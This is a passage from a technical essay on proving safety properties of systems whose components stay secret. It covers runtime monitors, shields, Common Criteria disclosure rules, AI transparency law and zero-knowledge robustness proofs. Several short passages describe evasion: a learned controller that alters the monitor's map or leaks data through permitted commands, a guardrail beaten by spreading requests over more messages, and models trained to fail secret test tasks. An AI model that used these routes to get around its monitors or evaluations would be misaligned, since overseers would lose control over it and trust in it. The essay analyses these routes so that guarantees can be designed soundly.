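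Write $v$ for the speed, $B$ for the braking rate, $A$ for the maximum acceleration and $T$ for the control cycle of 0.1 seconds. Stopping from 20 m/s takes $v^2/2B$, or 40 metres. But a controller that accelerates with 40 metres left will keep accelerating until its next decision. In 0.1 seconds the vehicle covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s, and from that speed it needs another 40.80 metres to stop. The controller may therefore accelerate only if the gap to the line is at least

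$$vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} = 2 + 0.01 + 40.80 \approx 42.8 \text{ metres}.$$

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* for a train that must stop before a given point. Suppose the train starts with enough room to stop. If the controller brakes, each metre travelled shortens the stopping distance by a metre, so there is still enough room. If it accelerates, there is also enough room, because the rule allows acceleration only when the train will still be able to stop in time at the end of the cycle. By induction, the train has room to stop after any number of cycles, whatever the controller chose in each.

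The real controller may issue a command to accelerate when the rule forbids it. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to use the safety proof itself to derive a monitor that catches such commands. The mathematical model represents the unknown controller as an arbitrary choice followed by a test. While the system runs, the monitor applies the same test to each command and replaces any that fails with a fallback proved safe, in this case braking. The monitor has to act early. If it only checked whether the vehicle had crossed the line, it would not intervene at 20 m/s with 39 metres left, when no controller could stop in time.

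The guarantee depends on several premises, and nearly all of them describe the vehicle.

| Premise | What it discloses |
|---|---|
| The brakes slow the vehicle by at least 5 m/s² | The quality of the brakes |
| Acceleration never exceeds 2 m/s² | The power of the motor, or a limit on it |
| The controller runs at least every 0.1 seconds | The timing of the control software |
| The monitor knows the speed and the gap | The vehicle measures both, and its makers trust the sensors |
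| The controller sends a command to brake or accelerate | The interface, but not how the controller chooses |

Leaving the numbers out of the text may not hide them. If the developer published only the minimum gaps at 10, 20 and 30 m/s (11.414, 42.814 and 94.214 metres), a reader who knew the formula could solve for $A$, $B$ and $T$. If the gaps were rounded to 11.4, 42.8 and 94.2 metres, the reader could still work out a braking rate of about 5 m/s², but many pairs of acceleration and cycle time would fit.

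A reader can't work out what the controller is by a similar calculation. It could be ten lines of code, a large neural network or a person with a joystick. The use of a monitor is a weak hint that the controller is hard to verify, since developers tend to put monitors around components they can't verify directly. A developer would reveal more by reporting how often the monitor steps in, because that depends on the controller.

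### Shields and the Simplex architecture

The same idea works for systems that are still learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and some of its early trials may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) puts a *shield* between the learner and its environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects any unsafe action the learner chooses. The safety guarantee holds from the first step of training, however badly the learner performs.

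One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the learner has to discover this.

Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield by treating safety as a game between the controller and the environment. The game's 602 states combine the safety rules with a coarse model of the tank, and none describes the learner. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. A reader could infer the 6 litres from the 93-litre limit, but would learn nothing about the learning algorithm.

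A shield that corrects actions works whatever the learner proposes. The learner may still propose unsafe actions after training, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on. The guarantee covers the learner and the shield together, so it doesn't apply if the learner is used alone.

Control engineers call the general pattern the Simplex architecture, and first proposed it for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents the architecture as a practical complement to verification while complete proofs about realistic learned systems remain infeasible.

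Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, applied this approach to a mobile robot whose main controller had learned by imitating demonstrations. The certificate covers the backup controllers and identifies a *region of attraction* for each, the set of states from which that backup can bring the robot back to stable motion. The learned controller may act only while a backup could still recover, so underestimating the region restricts it needlessly. To give it more freedom, Jäger and colleagues work out the region for the current situation and choose among several backups. The robot stayed safe in their tests even when they deliberately introduced faults. A guarantee of this kind need not describe the learned controller, but it requires a detailed account of what the backups can do.

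Some recent versions go further and treat the internals of both the main controller and the backup as unknown. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) mentions these "black-box" Simplex designs.

### Three ways to lose the guarantee

An interface guarantee applies to the real system only if that system *refines* the abstract one, meaning the model allows everything the real system can do. In the braking example, a vehicle that brakes harder than promised or checks its speed more often refines the model, but one that can manage only 4 m/s² on a wet road does not. If that vehicle accelerates at the minimum gap and then brakes as hard as it can, it crosses the line at about 9 m/s. The theorem is still correct, but it assumes stronger braking than this vehicle has. Mitsch and Platzer write that "all bets are off" when a system no longer fits its model.

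A monitor can check for this too, by comparing each measured change in speed and position with what the model allows. But on the wet road, it would detect the weak brakes only after the vehicle had started braking. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a monitor that looks one cycle ahead and allows for a limited departure from the model. They have to specify the largest departure, because no monitor can guarantee safety if anything could happen between measurements. One version of their water-tank model includes limits on sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbances. Each limit makes the guarantee more realistic, and a reader can learn more about the equipment from it.

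Every effect that matters also has to pass through the interface. Suppose the vehicle's learned controller updates the map the monitor uses to locate the line. If the controller moves the line 10 metres further away on the map, it can make the vehicle stop 10 metres too late, even though the monitor approved every command to brake or accelerate. The proof covered the commands but assumed the map was correct. To restore the guarantee, the developer would have to remove the controller's access to the map, or add map updates to the interface and check them too.

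However well an interface is sealed, a guarantee over it can only cover properties that can be stated in terms of what crosses it. This rules out truthfulness, for example. A monitor on a chatbot's output could block messages that are too long, go to the wrong address or contain a credit card number, but it can't tell from the words "the bridge is open" whether the bridge is open, because the words are the same either way. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses the verification language Dafny to prove limits on the actions of AI agents for any model inside an agent framework, and it excludes truthfulness and non-deception from its guarantee. A developer could try to give the monitor a model of the world to check answers against, but that model would need its own guarantee, and nobody has such a guarantee for most questions.

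Other properties are easy to state over an interface but false for some of the components behind it. For example, "the vehicle eventually arrives" refers only to positions and times, but a controller that always brakes would satisfy the safety rule and never arrive. Arrival therefore can't be proved for all controllers, and a buyer who wants to know whether the vehicle performs well still needs evidence about the controller itself.

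### Why secrecy can fail when safety survives

The braking guarantee carries over from the abstract controller to a real one because it concerns one run of the system at a time. A run is safe if the vehicle never crosses the line, and the proof covers every run the abstract controller allows. A real controller that follows the rule produces only some of those runs, so each one is already proven safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) relies on this when it turns verified limits for self-driving cars into specific controllers, since the proof also applies to those controllers.

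Many secrecy properties concern several runs at once, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives that name to properties of sets of runs and shows with a small example how refinement can break them. Let $h$ be a secret bit.

> Specification: output 0, output 1, or output $h$.
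>
> Implementation: output $h$.

The specification allows an output of 0 or 1 whatever the secret $h$ is, so it satisfies the policy that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. The implementation does only what the specification allows, but it outputs $h$ every time.

The policy is already fairly weak. If a system picked each of the three options a third of the time, its output would match $h$ in two thirds of cases and leak about 0.42 bits by the min-entropy measure, whereas the implementation leaks the full bit.

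Refinement can also break guarantees that have nothing to do with secrecy. A promise that the average response time over all runs is below one second can fail if an implementation keeps the slow runs and drops the fast ones. Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement is safe for exactly those properties that stay true no matter which runs are removed. Some secrecy properties meet this condition. Observational determinism, for example, requires that runs which start out looking the same to an ordinary user go on looking the same, and removing runs can't create a difference between the ones that remain. For properties that don't meet the condition, Mantel (2001) proposed special forms of refinement that preserve them, but these give a developer less freedom in how to build the component.

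The vehicle has the same weakness. When the line is far away, the safety rule permits both braking and accelerating. A controller with access to a passenger's private data could use that choice to send one bit per cycle, or ten bits a second, to anyone watching from the roadside. The monitor would approve every command. No proof that covers all controllers can exclude this, because some controllers would do it. The simplest remedy is to keep the private data from the controller. The guarantee then depends on a premise about what data the controller receives.

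### What the developer discloses in exchange

A developer who hides a component this way still has to produce evidence about the component's surroundings. For the vehicle, somebody has to show that the brakes achieve 5 m/s² in all the conditions the guarantee covers, that the sensors are accurate enough, and that the controller can't reach the brakes, the monitor or the map by another route. Engineers have long experience testing brakes and very little experience proving things about large neural networks, so this may be a good trade even for a developer with nothing to hide. Developers make a similar trade with the worst-case threat models described earlier, where they assume the worst about a model's abilities and rely on the safeguards.

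A less detailed description of the environment also leaves the component less freedom. Alshiekh and colleagues can work from a coarse model, but their shield must then allow for things that might never happen. Feng and colleagues let a shield become less strict as it learns about its surroundings. In one of their examples, the designers know only roughly how a train responds to commands, and the shield narrows down the response from measurements made on the way. To prove this safe, they have to specify the general form of the response and the amount of noise in the acceleration sensor. Another version, for tracks of unknown slope, needs a limit on how quickly the effect of the slope can change along the track, and neither specification includes the learned controller.

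The developer could publish a less precise description, but the monitor's behaviour would have to change with it. Suppose the developer doesn't want to reveal that its brakes achieve 5 m/s² and publishes "at least 4". If the monitor still assumed 5, the published guarantee would be false for a vehicle whose brakes achieve only 4.5. To make the guarantee true, the developer has to set the monitor to 4 as well, which raises the minimum gap from 42.8 to about 53.0 metres. The vehicle then has to stop accelerating about 10 metres earlier than necessary every time it approaches a line at 20 m/s.

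Whether the trade protects anything depends on which part was secret. A train's braking rate and signalling rules are probably familiar to its operator, its regulator and the maker's competitors, so a guarantee that states them adds little to the baseline and keeps the controller private. A company that runs an AI agent on its internal network is much worse off. It can leave out the model's architecture, training and size, but it has to describe which systems the agent can reach and which actions the monitor checks. That description could be more useful than the architecture to an attacker looking for a way around the monitor.

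## Which parts of a guarantee have to be public?

Security certification has had a written answer to this question since 2006. Makers of smart cards, firewalls and other IT products can have them evaluated under an international standard called the Common Criteria. The maker writes a *security target*, which identifies the product and lists the threats it should withstand, the assumptions about its surroundings, and the security requirements it meets. An independent evaluator then checks the product against this document.

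The security target has to accompany the public certification report, but it may contain design secrets. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *ST sanitising for publication* (2006) therefore lets the maker publish a version called the *ST-lite*, with proprietary technical information removed or paraphrased. How much the maker may cut depends on the part of the security target. The middle column gives the nearest equivalent to each part in an AI guarantee.

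| Part of the security target | Equivalent in an AI guarantee | In the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Name and version of the system | Normally contains no secrets, so it stays |
| Product description | Architecture and components | The maker may shorten it |
| Assumptions, threats and security policies | Premises, including the threat model | Must stay in full |
| Security objectives | The promise in plain words | Must stay in full |
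| Security requirements | Specification | Must stay, but the maker may cut design details from the notes |
| Summary of security functions | List of safeguards | Must include every function, but can omit how it works |
| Rationale | Proof or argument | The maker may cut proprietary details |

The maker can't omit anything that readers need to understand the product's security properties or the scope of the evaluation. The evaluator works from the complete text. Nobody formally evaluates the ST-lite, but the evaluator or the certification body (the organisation that issues the certificate) checks it against the full version. The certification body also has to approve it for publication. The certification report refers to both versions, so readers know a fuller one exists.

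### What survives in a real ST-lite

Samsung's *ST (Security Target) Lite* (2025) covers the S3NSN6H, a chip for bank cards, SIM cards and identity cards. Samsung has updated it for the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria and last revised it in September 2025. Some headings have changed since 2006, but the document still keeps and omits the same parts. The 2006 procedure is also still on the Common Criteria website, so it seems to remain in force.

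A surprising amount of the design remains public. Samsung gives the processor model, the memory sizes (3,072 kilobytes of flash and 112 of general-purpose RAM), a block diagram of the chip, and the names of ten sites involved in developing and making it. The cuts mostly affect the defences. In the list of features, the heading "Filters" has nothing under it, and the detectors for abnormal conditions get one line. Samsung explains in a later chapter that the detectors react before a fault can compromise the chip, but doesn't give the voltages or temperatures that trigger them. Card makers who need more detail receive manuals as encrypted files by email.

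Samsung says the chip's design needs protection because attacks that manipulate the chip or make it malfunction usually require information about its circuits, built-in software or configuration.

All ten threats are there, but a reader who already knows that the S3NSN6H is a security chip learns almost nothing from them. Eight come from a protection profile, a public template of threats and requirements for one type of product. Any chip certified against the same profile has to deal with its standard threats, such as an attacker who measures the chip's power consumption to work out secret data.

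### Why the rule divides the document this way

A buyer may have to make an assumption true. Samsung's chip, for example, encrypts data but leaves the generation of keys to the software that the card maker adds. A card maker who didn't know this might add software that doesn't generate them, and the certificate would be no help. Buyers also need to know the threats and requirements so that they can compare them with the dangers they face.

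The rationale is different because an evaluator can check it once on behalf of every buyer. Samsung writes that evaluators of a chip at this level of assurance should have access to the low-level design and all the source code. Buyers then have to trust the evaluator about the part they can't read.

The rule would suit the digit classifier from the first section. Its developer would publish the version, the distance, the 100 inputs and the number format, and could keep the layers and the certificate file private.

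### When the assumptions are the sensitive part

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement allows cuts to a published security target only to protect proprietary information, and allows none to the threats or assumptions. Publishing these is safe for a smart card. A criminal gains little from reading that somebody might probe the chip, because probing it takes equipment, skill and knowledge of the design.

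An attack on an AI system may take much less. Suppose a developer proves that a guardrail stops harmful requests, on the assumption that nobody spreads a request over more than five messages. An attacker who reads this will know to try six, without knowing anything about the guardrail's architecture. But a bank that uses the guardrail in its own chatbot also needs the number, so that it can limit the length of conversations or add another check. The 2006 rule doesn't account for an assumption that the buyer needs and an attacker can use.

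Detailed descriptions of threats can be sensitive too, since they may reveal what the model can do. A public profile for chatbots would remove part of this problem, because every developer would have to address the same threats. But it wouldn't help with the five-message limit, because that limit is specific to one guardrail.

The developer could publish a vaguer sentence, such as "this guarantee does not cover harmful requests spread over long conversations", and give customers the number in confidence, much as Samsung does with its manuals. This works best with a few known customers. If anyone can sign up, an attacker can also get the number, or find it by trial and error. In that case, the developer would do better to fix the guardrail.

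### What California and the EU leave to the developer

Current AI law lets developers withhold dangerous details. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, enacted as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

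A developer that redacts something has to describe "the character and justification of the redaction" and keep the redacted text for five years. The description only has to go as far as the reasons for the redaction permit, so a sufficiently sensitive redaction could come with hardly any explanation. The developer also decides which redactions are "necessary", and the redaction clause doesn't require anyone to approve them or compare the redacted version with the original.

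The word "summaries" may give developers even more freedom than the redaction clause. A developer that leaves an awkward assumption out of a summary hasn't obviously redacted anything, so it may not have to justify the omission or retain what it left out. But SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that omitted the five-message limit and claimed that the guardrail stops all harmful requests could break that rule, unless the developer made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

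Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models used only inside the company, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces an earlier version of the bill, which would also have required yearly independent audits, starting in 2030, of whether large developers had followed their own safety protocols. The final law does not require these audits.

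The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, takes a similar approach. Its chapter on safety and security asks signatories to publish summaries of their safety framework and of their report on each model, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report has to describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment at a high level. Companies may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would make the safeguards less effective if published. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

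| | Common Criteria rule | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for cutting | Proprietary information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Effective safeguards, commercial sensitivity |
| Must assumptions and threats stay in full? | Yes | No | No |
| Who approves the public text? | The certification body | Nobody in advance | Nobody in advance |
| Who has the full text? | The maker, the evaluator and the certification body | The developer | The developer and the EU's AI Office |

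The 2006 rule guarantees that readers get the assumptions, but it is too rigid when an assumption is dangerous to publish. California and the EU allow for that danger but don't guarantee that any particular assumption will be published. A better rule for AI might keep the Common Criteria list of protected parts and allow an exception for public safety, but only if someone other than the developer approves each use.

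### When the test itself is secret

In all these cases, readers can at least find out the rules. But in June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves the decision about each model to the director of the National Security Agency. It also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

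The White House finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published.

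The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the framework on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight, which companies can release their products and which customers get access. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to hand over the key documents. The refusal covers all 30 records, including a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account of the government's October 30 letter by the small news site Bot Mutiny. The government's reasons for withholding the framework include national security, although the official's remark in August had implied that it was unclassified.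 Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling by November 6.

### What a secret pass is worth

The order doesn't create a pass or a licence, and it explicitly rules out mandatory approval. But a company could still advertise that its model had been through federal review, and customers might treat that as a pass.

Suppose 30 percent of new models have a dangerous cyber capability. A strict test lets through 5 percent of the dangerous models and 90 percent of the others. A lax test lets through 80 percent of the dangerous models and 95 percent of the others. After a pass, the probability that a model is dangerous is

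$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.05}{0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 2\% \quad \text{(strict)}, \qquad \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 27\% \quad \text{(lax)}.$$

A customer who considers the two tests equally likely should put the probability at about 16 percent after a pass. The customer also can't tell whether the government has changed the threshold between models, so two passes may not mean the same thing.

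Secrecy can also hide that a specification is vague. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. A columnist at Semafor suspects that the government isn't hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

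There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact test tasks could train its model to fail or refuse them while leaving it able to do very similar ones. Foreign governments might also learn from the tasks which weaknesses American agencies know about or which attacks those agencies fear most. Semafor adds that the review could give the US government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private.

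These reasons justify hiding the tasks, and perhaps the threshold, but they are much weaker for the rest of the framework. Learner drivers know which skills the examiner will assess without knowing the route. The government could likewise name the skills it tests, the model version, the access its testers had and what follows from each result. A customer could then judge whether the review was relevant to the risk in question. The list of trusted partners is a harder case, because the government says it comes from companies' confidential customer lists.

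The public has few other sources to compare with a secret review. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI models had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

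## Can cryptography prove the property while hiding the system?

Under the Common Criteria, buyers rely on an evaluator who has read the secret parts of the document. Cryptography can sometimes remove the need for this evaluator by letting a developer prove to anyone that a network has a stated property without revealing its weights. But the statement still reveals anything the developer includes in it.

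### Commitments and witnesses

The developer first has to fix the hidden network. Otherwise it could prove a claim about one network and later pretend that the claim was about another. A *commitment* prevents this. In a simple version, the developer publishes

$$c = H(w, r),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $r$ is a long random number, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. The commitment is *binding* if nobody can find other weights that produce the same $c$, and *hiding* if $c$ reveals nothing about $w$. Hiding depends on the random number. If the developer hashed the weights alone, a reader who suspected that they came from an open model could hash that model too and compare the strings.

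A *zero-knowledge proof* then shows that the developer knows a secret $w$, called the *witness*, for which

$$R(s, w) = 0.$$

Here $s$ is the public statement and $R$ is a calculation that both sides normally know. For example, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who sends an input to a company and gets a prediction back. The statement is the input and the prediction, the witness is the model's weights, and $R$ is the difference between the model's output and the prediction. A true claim passes the check, a false one almost never does, and the checker learns nothing about the witness except that a suitable one exists.

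A verifier can check a calculation without seeing the numbers in it. Suppose the developer claims that one committed matrix is the product of two others. Both sides of that equation can be written as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree on at most $d$ points, so if the two sides match at a point chosen at random from about $2^{254}$ possibilities, the claim is almost certainly true. The developer masks the values it reveals at that point, so they carry no information about the matrices.

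A zero-knowledge proof therefore hides only the witness. By design, it discloses everything in the statement and the fact that the statement is true, which can be informative. For example, a valid proof at a large radius suggests that the developer trained the network to be provable, even if the proof hides the weights.

### How PANDA proves local robustness

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) applies this to local robustness with a system called PANDA. PANDA builds on CROWN, a verifier that propagates bounds as linear functions of the input. For the digit classifier, the claim might be that the score for "1" never exceeds the score for "7" within distance $\varepsilon$ of a given image. The proof takes five steps.

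1. The developer and the checker agree on the image, the distance, the claim and the architecture.
2. The developer runs CROWN privately on a quantised copy of the network, in which integers represent all the numbers. For each layer, CROWN works backwards to the input to find linear bounds on every neuron. The developer keeps all the intermediate results.
3. The developer commits to the weights and to these results.
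4. It proves that each result follows from the earlier ones. Polynomial checks cover the matrix arithmetic, and proofs that a hidden number appears in a public table cover most of the rest. The last proof shows that the final bound satisfies the claim.
5. The checker works out from the architecture which proofs it should have received, and rejects the whole set if any is missing, superfluous or wrong.

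Much of the work in CROWN is choosing good lines to bound each neuron. PANDA does that search outside the proof and proves only that the chosen lines are valid, which takes far less computation.

| Public item | What it discloses |
|---|---|
| Input and distance | The kind of data, and the threat model |
| Claim | The network's answer on this input, and the rival classes covered |
| Number of layers and their widths | The exact number of parameters |
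| Activation function and lookup tables | The type of unit, and the precision of the arithmetic |
| Commitment to the weights | If the developer reuses it, that two guarantees concern the same network |

A different method lets a developer keep the input and the distance out of this list. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, the model's owner and the input's owner run CROWN jointly without seeing each other's data. According to Zhong and colleagues, this assumes that the model's owner follows the protocol honestly, and nobody else can check the result afterwards. The method therefore suits a private test better than a published guarantee.

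### Proving a bound without saying which case applies

Even a correct proof can leak information about the system if its form depends on the weights. For example, CROWN bounds each ReLU unit from below with a line of slope 0 or 1, depending on which side of zero most of the unit's range lies. Stating the slope would reveal something about that range, so the developer instead proves that the hidden slope $a$ satisfies $a(a-1)=0$, which holds whether $a$ is 0 or 1.

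Smooth activation functions such as tanh are harder. The developer must show that a line $h(z)$ stays above the curve $\sigma(z)$ over a neuron's range, from $l$ to $u$. The gap between them is smallest at an end of the range or at a point where the curve has the same slope as the line. There are at most two of these equal-slope points, $z_1 \le 0 \le z_2$. In the obvious proof, the developer would state whether each one lies to the left of the range, lies to the right of it, or has the line above the curve.

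These answers depend on $l$ and $u$, which depend on the weights. PANDA's largest test network has 3,072 hidden neurons. Each neuron needs an upper and a lower line, so the developer would publish four three-way answers per neuron. By the capacity formula, these answers could leak up to $3{,}072 \times 4 \times \log_2 3$, or about 19,500 bits. A proof for another image would come with a new set of answers.

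Zhong and colleagues replace the cases with conditions that look the same for every neuron. For an upper line, the developer proves that the line is at or above the curve at $l$, $u$ and $z_1$, and that

$$(u - z_2)\,\bigl(h(z_2) - \sigma(z_2)\bigr) \ge 0 .$$

If $z_2$ lies inside the range, the first factor is positive, so the line can't be below the curve there. For a tanh neuron with a range from −1.5 to 1.5, CROWN's upper line touches the curve at about 0.63, and the product is zero. If the range is −1.5 to 0.2, $z_2$ is about 0.68, outside the range. Both factors are then negative, and the product is about 0.04. The checker learns only that neither product is negative.

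This test can reject a valid line if the line is still above the curve at a $z_2$ beyond the range. Zhong and colleagues prove that CROWN never chooses such a line, so these rejections have no effect in practice.

### How fast it is, and what the measurements leave open

The networks in the table read handwritten digits. "Width" is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, and each proof covers one image.

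| Layers | Width | Activation | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| 2 | 1,024 | ReLU | 42 s | 1.7 s | 4 MB |
| 2 | 1,024 | tanh | 83 s | 3.6 s | 9 MB |
| 3 | 1,024 | ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| 4 | 1,024 | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| 4 | 1,024 | tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

The four-layer networks have 2.9 million parameters. Proving takes under six minutes on one processor core, and checking takes about ten seconds for the ReLU version. Running CROWN alone on that network takes less than half a second, so proving the result privately takes about 500 times as long. Across the 1,024-wide networks, Zhong and colleagues put the overhead at roughly 100 to 1,000 times for the developer and 20 to 50 times for the checker. For the ReLU version, proving a guarantee that covers 100 images would take more than six hours,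 and the proofs would total 1.7 gigabytes.

These times come from software that doesn't hide anything yet, because Zhong and colleagues chose, for simplicity, to implement variants of the proofs that are not zero-knowledge. They warn against using the code to protect confidential weights. They expect the zero-knowledge variants to increase proving time only by a small constant factor, which is plausible but untested.

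The other open question is rounding. A PANDA proof shows that the quantised calculation satisfies its constraints. Zhong and colleagues have not proved that this makes the quantised network robust, let alone an ordinary floating-point version. They found that PANDA's final bounds differed from CROWN's by up to 6.3 percent on the digit networks. PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had confirmed, but they ran it only on those claims. The experiment therefore could not have detected PANDA accepting a claim that CROWN would reject, which is the error that matters for safety.

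Azkaban, another 2026 system, addresses that weakness. Zhong and colleagues report that it uses a different verifier and tracks rounding errors with intervals, so that a proof remains sound after quantisation. Although they also report that PANDA generates proofs faster and makes them much smaller, a regulator might reasonably prefer Azkaban.

The older FairProof, from 2024, handles only ReLU networks and lists every possible combination of on and off units, so its proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. On a network with hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons, it took 66 seconds, while PANDA took 35, but its proof was 19 kilobytes, compared with PANDA's 4 megabytes. On the smallest digit network, four of FairProof's five attempts ran for over an hour without finishing, and the fifth ran out of memory. Zhong and colleagues had to rewrite part of FairProof to test it because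 its developers never released that part.

### Proofs about training data

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAUDIT, an earlier system with a broader aim. The system lets a developer commit to its training data and final weights and prove that training on the data produced the weights. An outsider can then propose a function of the data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted images. The developer publishes the result with a proof that it ran the function on the committed data and weights. Audits could cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

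By its own description, ZKAUDIT hides the weights "but not architecture". It also reveals the size of the dataset, because the developer posts a separate commitment for each training example and anyone can count them. The result of the audit is public too. If the audit function returned the first weight, the result would reveal that weight even if the proof were perfectly zero-knowledge. A developer therefore has to decide which audit questions to answer, and count the answers among its disclosures.

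### Moving the architecture into the witness

*TeleSparse* takes the architecture to be public as well, and notes that earlier work did the same. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, find that many systems still reveal it even when they hide the weights. The reason is that the checker normally needs to know the calculation $R$. One common format writes $R$ as

$$(Az) \circ (Bz) = Cz,$$

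where $z$ lists every number in the computation and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ specify which numbers each step combines, so for a neural network they amount to a wiring diagram.

Allen and colleagues describe newer methods that hide the diagram too. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for convolutional networks, whose layer order, filter sizes and shortcut connections would otherwise be public. The developer commits to the diagram as well as the weights, and proves that the diagram is valid. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could commit to a diagram that left the output unconstrained, and then "prove" any answer. On VGG16, a well-known image network, hiding the architecture made proving about 30 percent slower than the best existing method when the developer proved 64 cases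 together.

*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) hides the wiring by proving each matrix operation separately, then publishing only a proof that those proofs are correct. A later paper from the same team, *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (2026), instead encodes the wiring in sparse matrices. The team expects this method to scale to a billion parameters.

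All three methods prove that a hidden network computed something correctly. To prove robustness, a developer would have to express CROWN's calculation in the same hidden form, and that calculation is much longer than one run of the network. Allen and colleagues also warn that hiding the architecture rules out shortcuts designed for a particular type of network.

### Padding, and what proof size reveals

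A less demanding option is to publish a false size. Zhong and colleagues suggest padding a network with dummy layers and weights, though they report no test of it. Earlier, *PolyDNN* (2021) added dummy units at random places and set their outgoing weights to zero so that they didn't affect the result.

CROWN's running time grows in proportion to $m^2n^3$ for $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, and PANDA's does too. If a developer presents a network with 2 layers of width 512 as one with 4 layers of width 1,024, the work grows by a factor of

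$$\left(\frac{4}{2}\right)^2 \left(\frac{1024}{512}\right)^3 = 4 \times 8 = 32 .$$

The actual slowdown would probably be smaller at this size, because fixed overhead takes up most of the time. Two-layer ReLU networks took 23 seconds at width 20 and 42 seconds at width 1,024, so one of width 512 should fall in between. The padded network would take about 226 seconds, or 5 to 10 times as long. For larger networks, the slowdown should be closer to 32 times.

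Extra layers can also make the proof fail. A dummy ReLU layer passes its inputs on unchanged because the previous ReLU layer never outputs a negative number. But CROWN's lower bound on those outputs can be negative. Its bounds must then cover the case where dummy units switch off, so they widen, and a claim that CROWN could prove before may become inconclusive. The developer can prevent this by adding a constant that keeps every input to the dummy layer positive and subtracting it in the next layer. This doesn't work for tanh, which changes every number except zero, so a dummy tanh layer can only approximate its input.

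After padding, a reader still knows the activation function, the sizes of the input and output, and an upper limit on depth and width. If developers agreed on four standard sizes and always padded to one of them, the published size would leak at most 2 bits of information. The service's response time might still reveal that a small network had been padded to look large.

The length of a proof can reveal the network's size too. PANDA's proofs grow with depth and are longer for tanh than for ReLU. This adds nothing when the architecture is public, but if the developer hid the architecture, proof length would be a clue to it. The clue would be ambiguous, because a 9-megabyte proof fits both a three-layer ReLU network and a two-layer tanh network of the same width.

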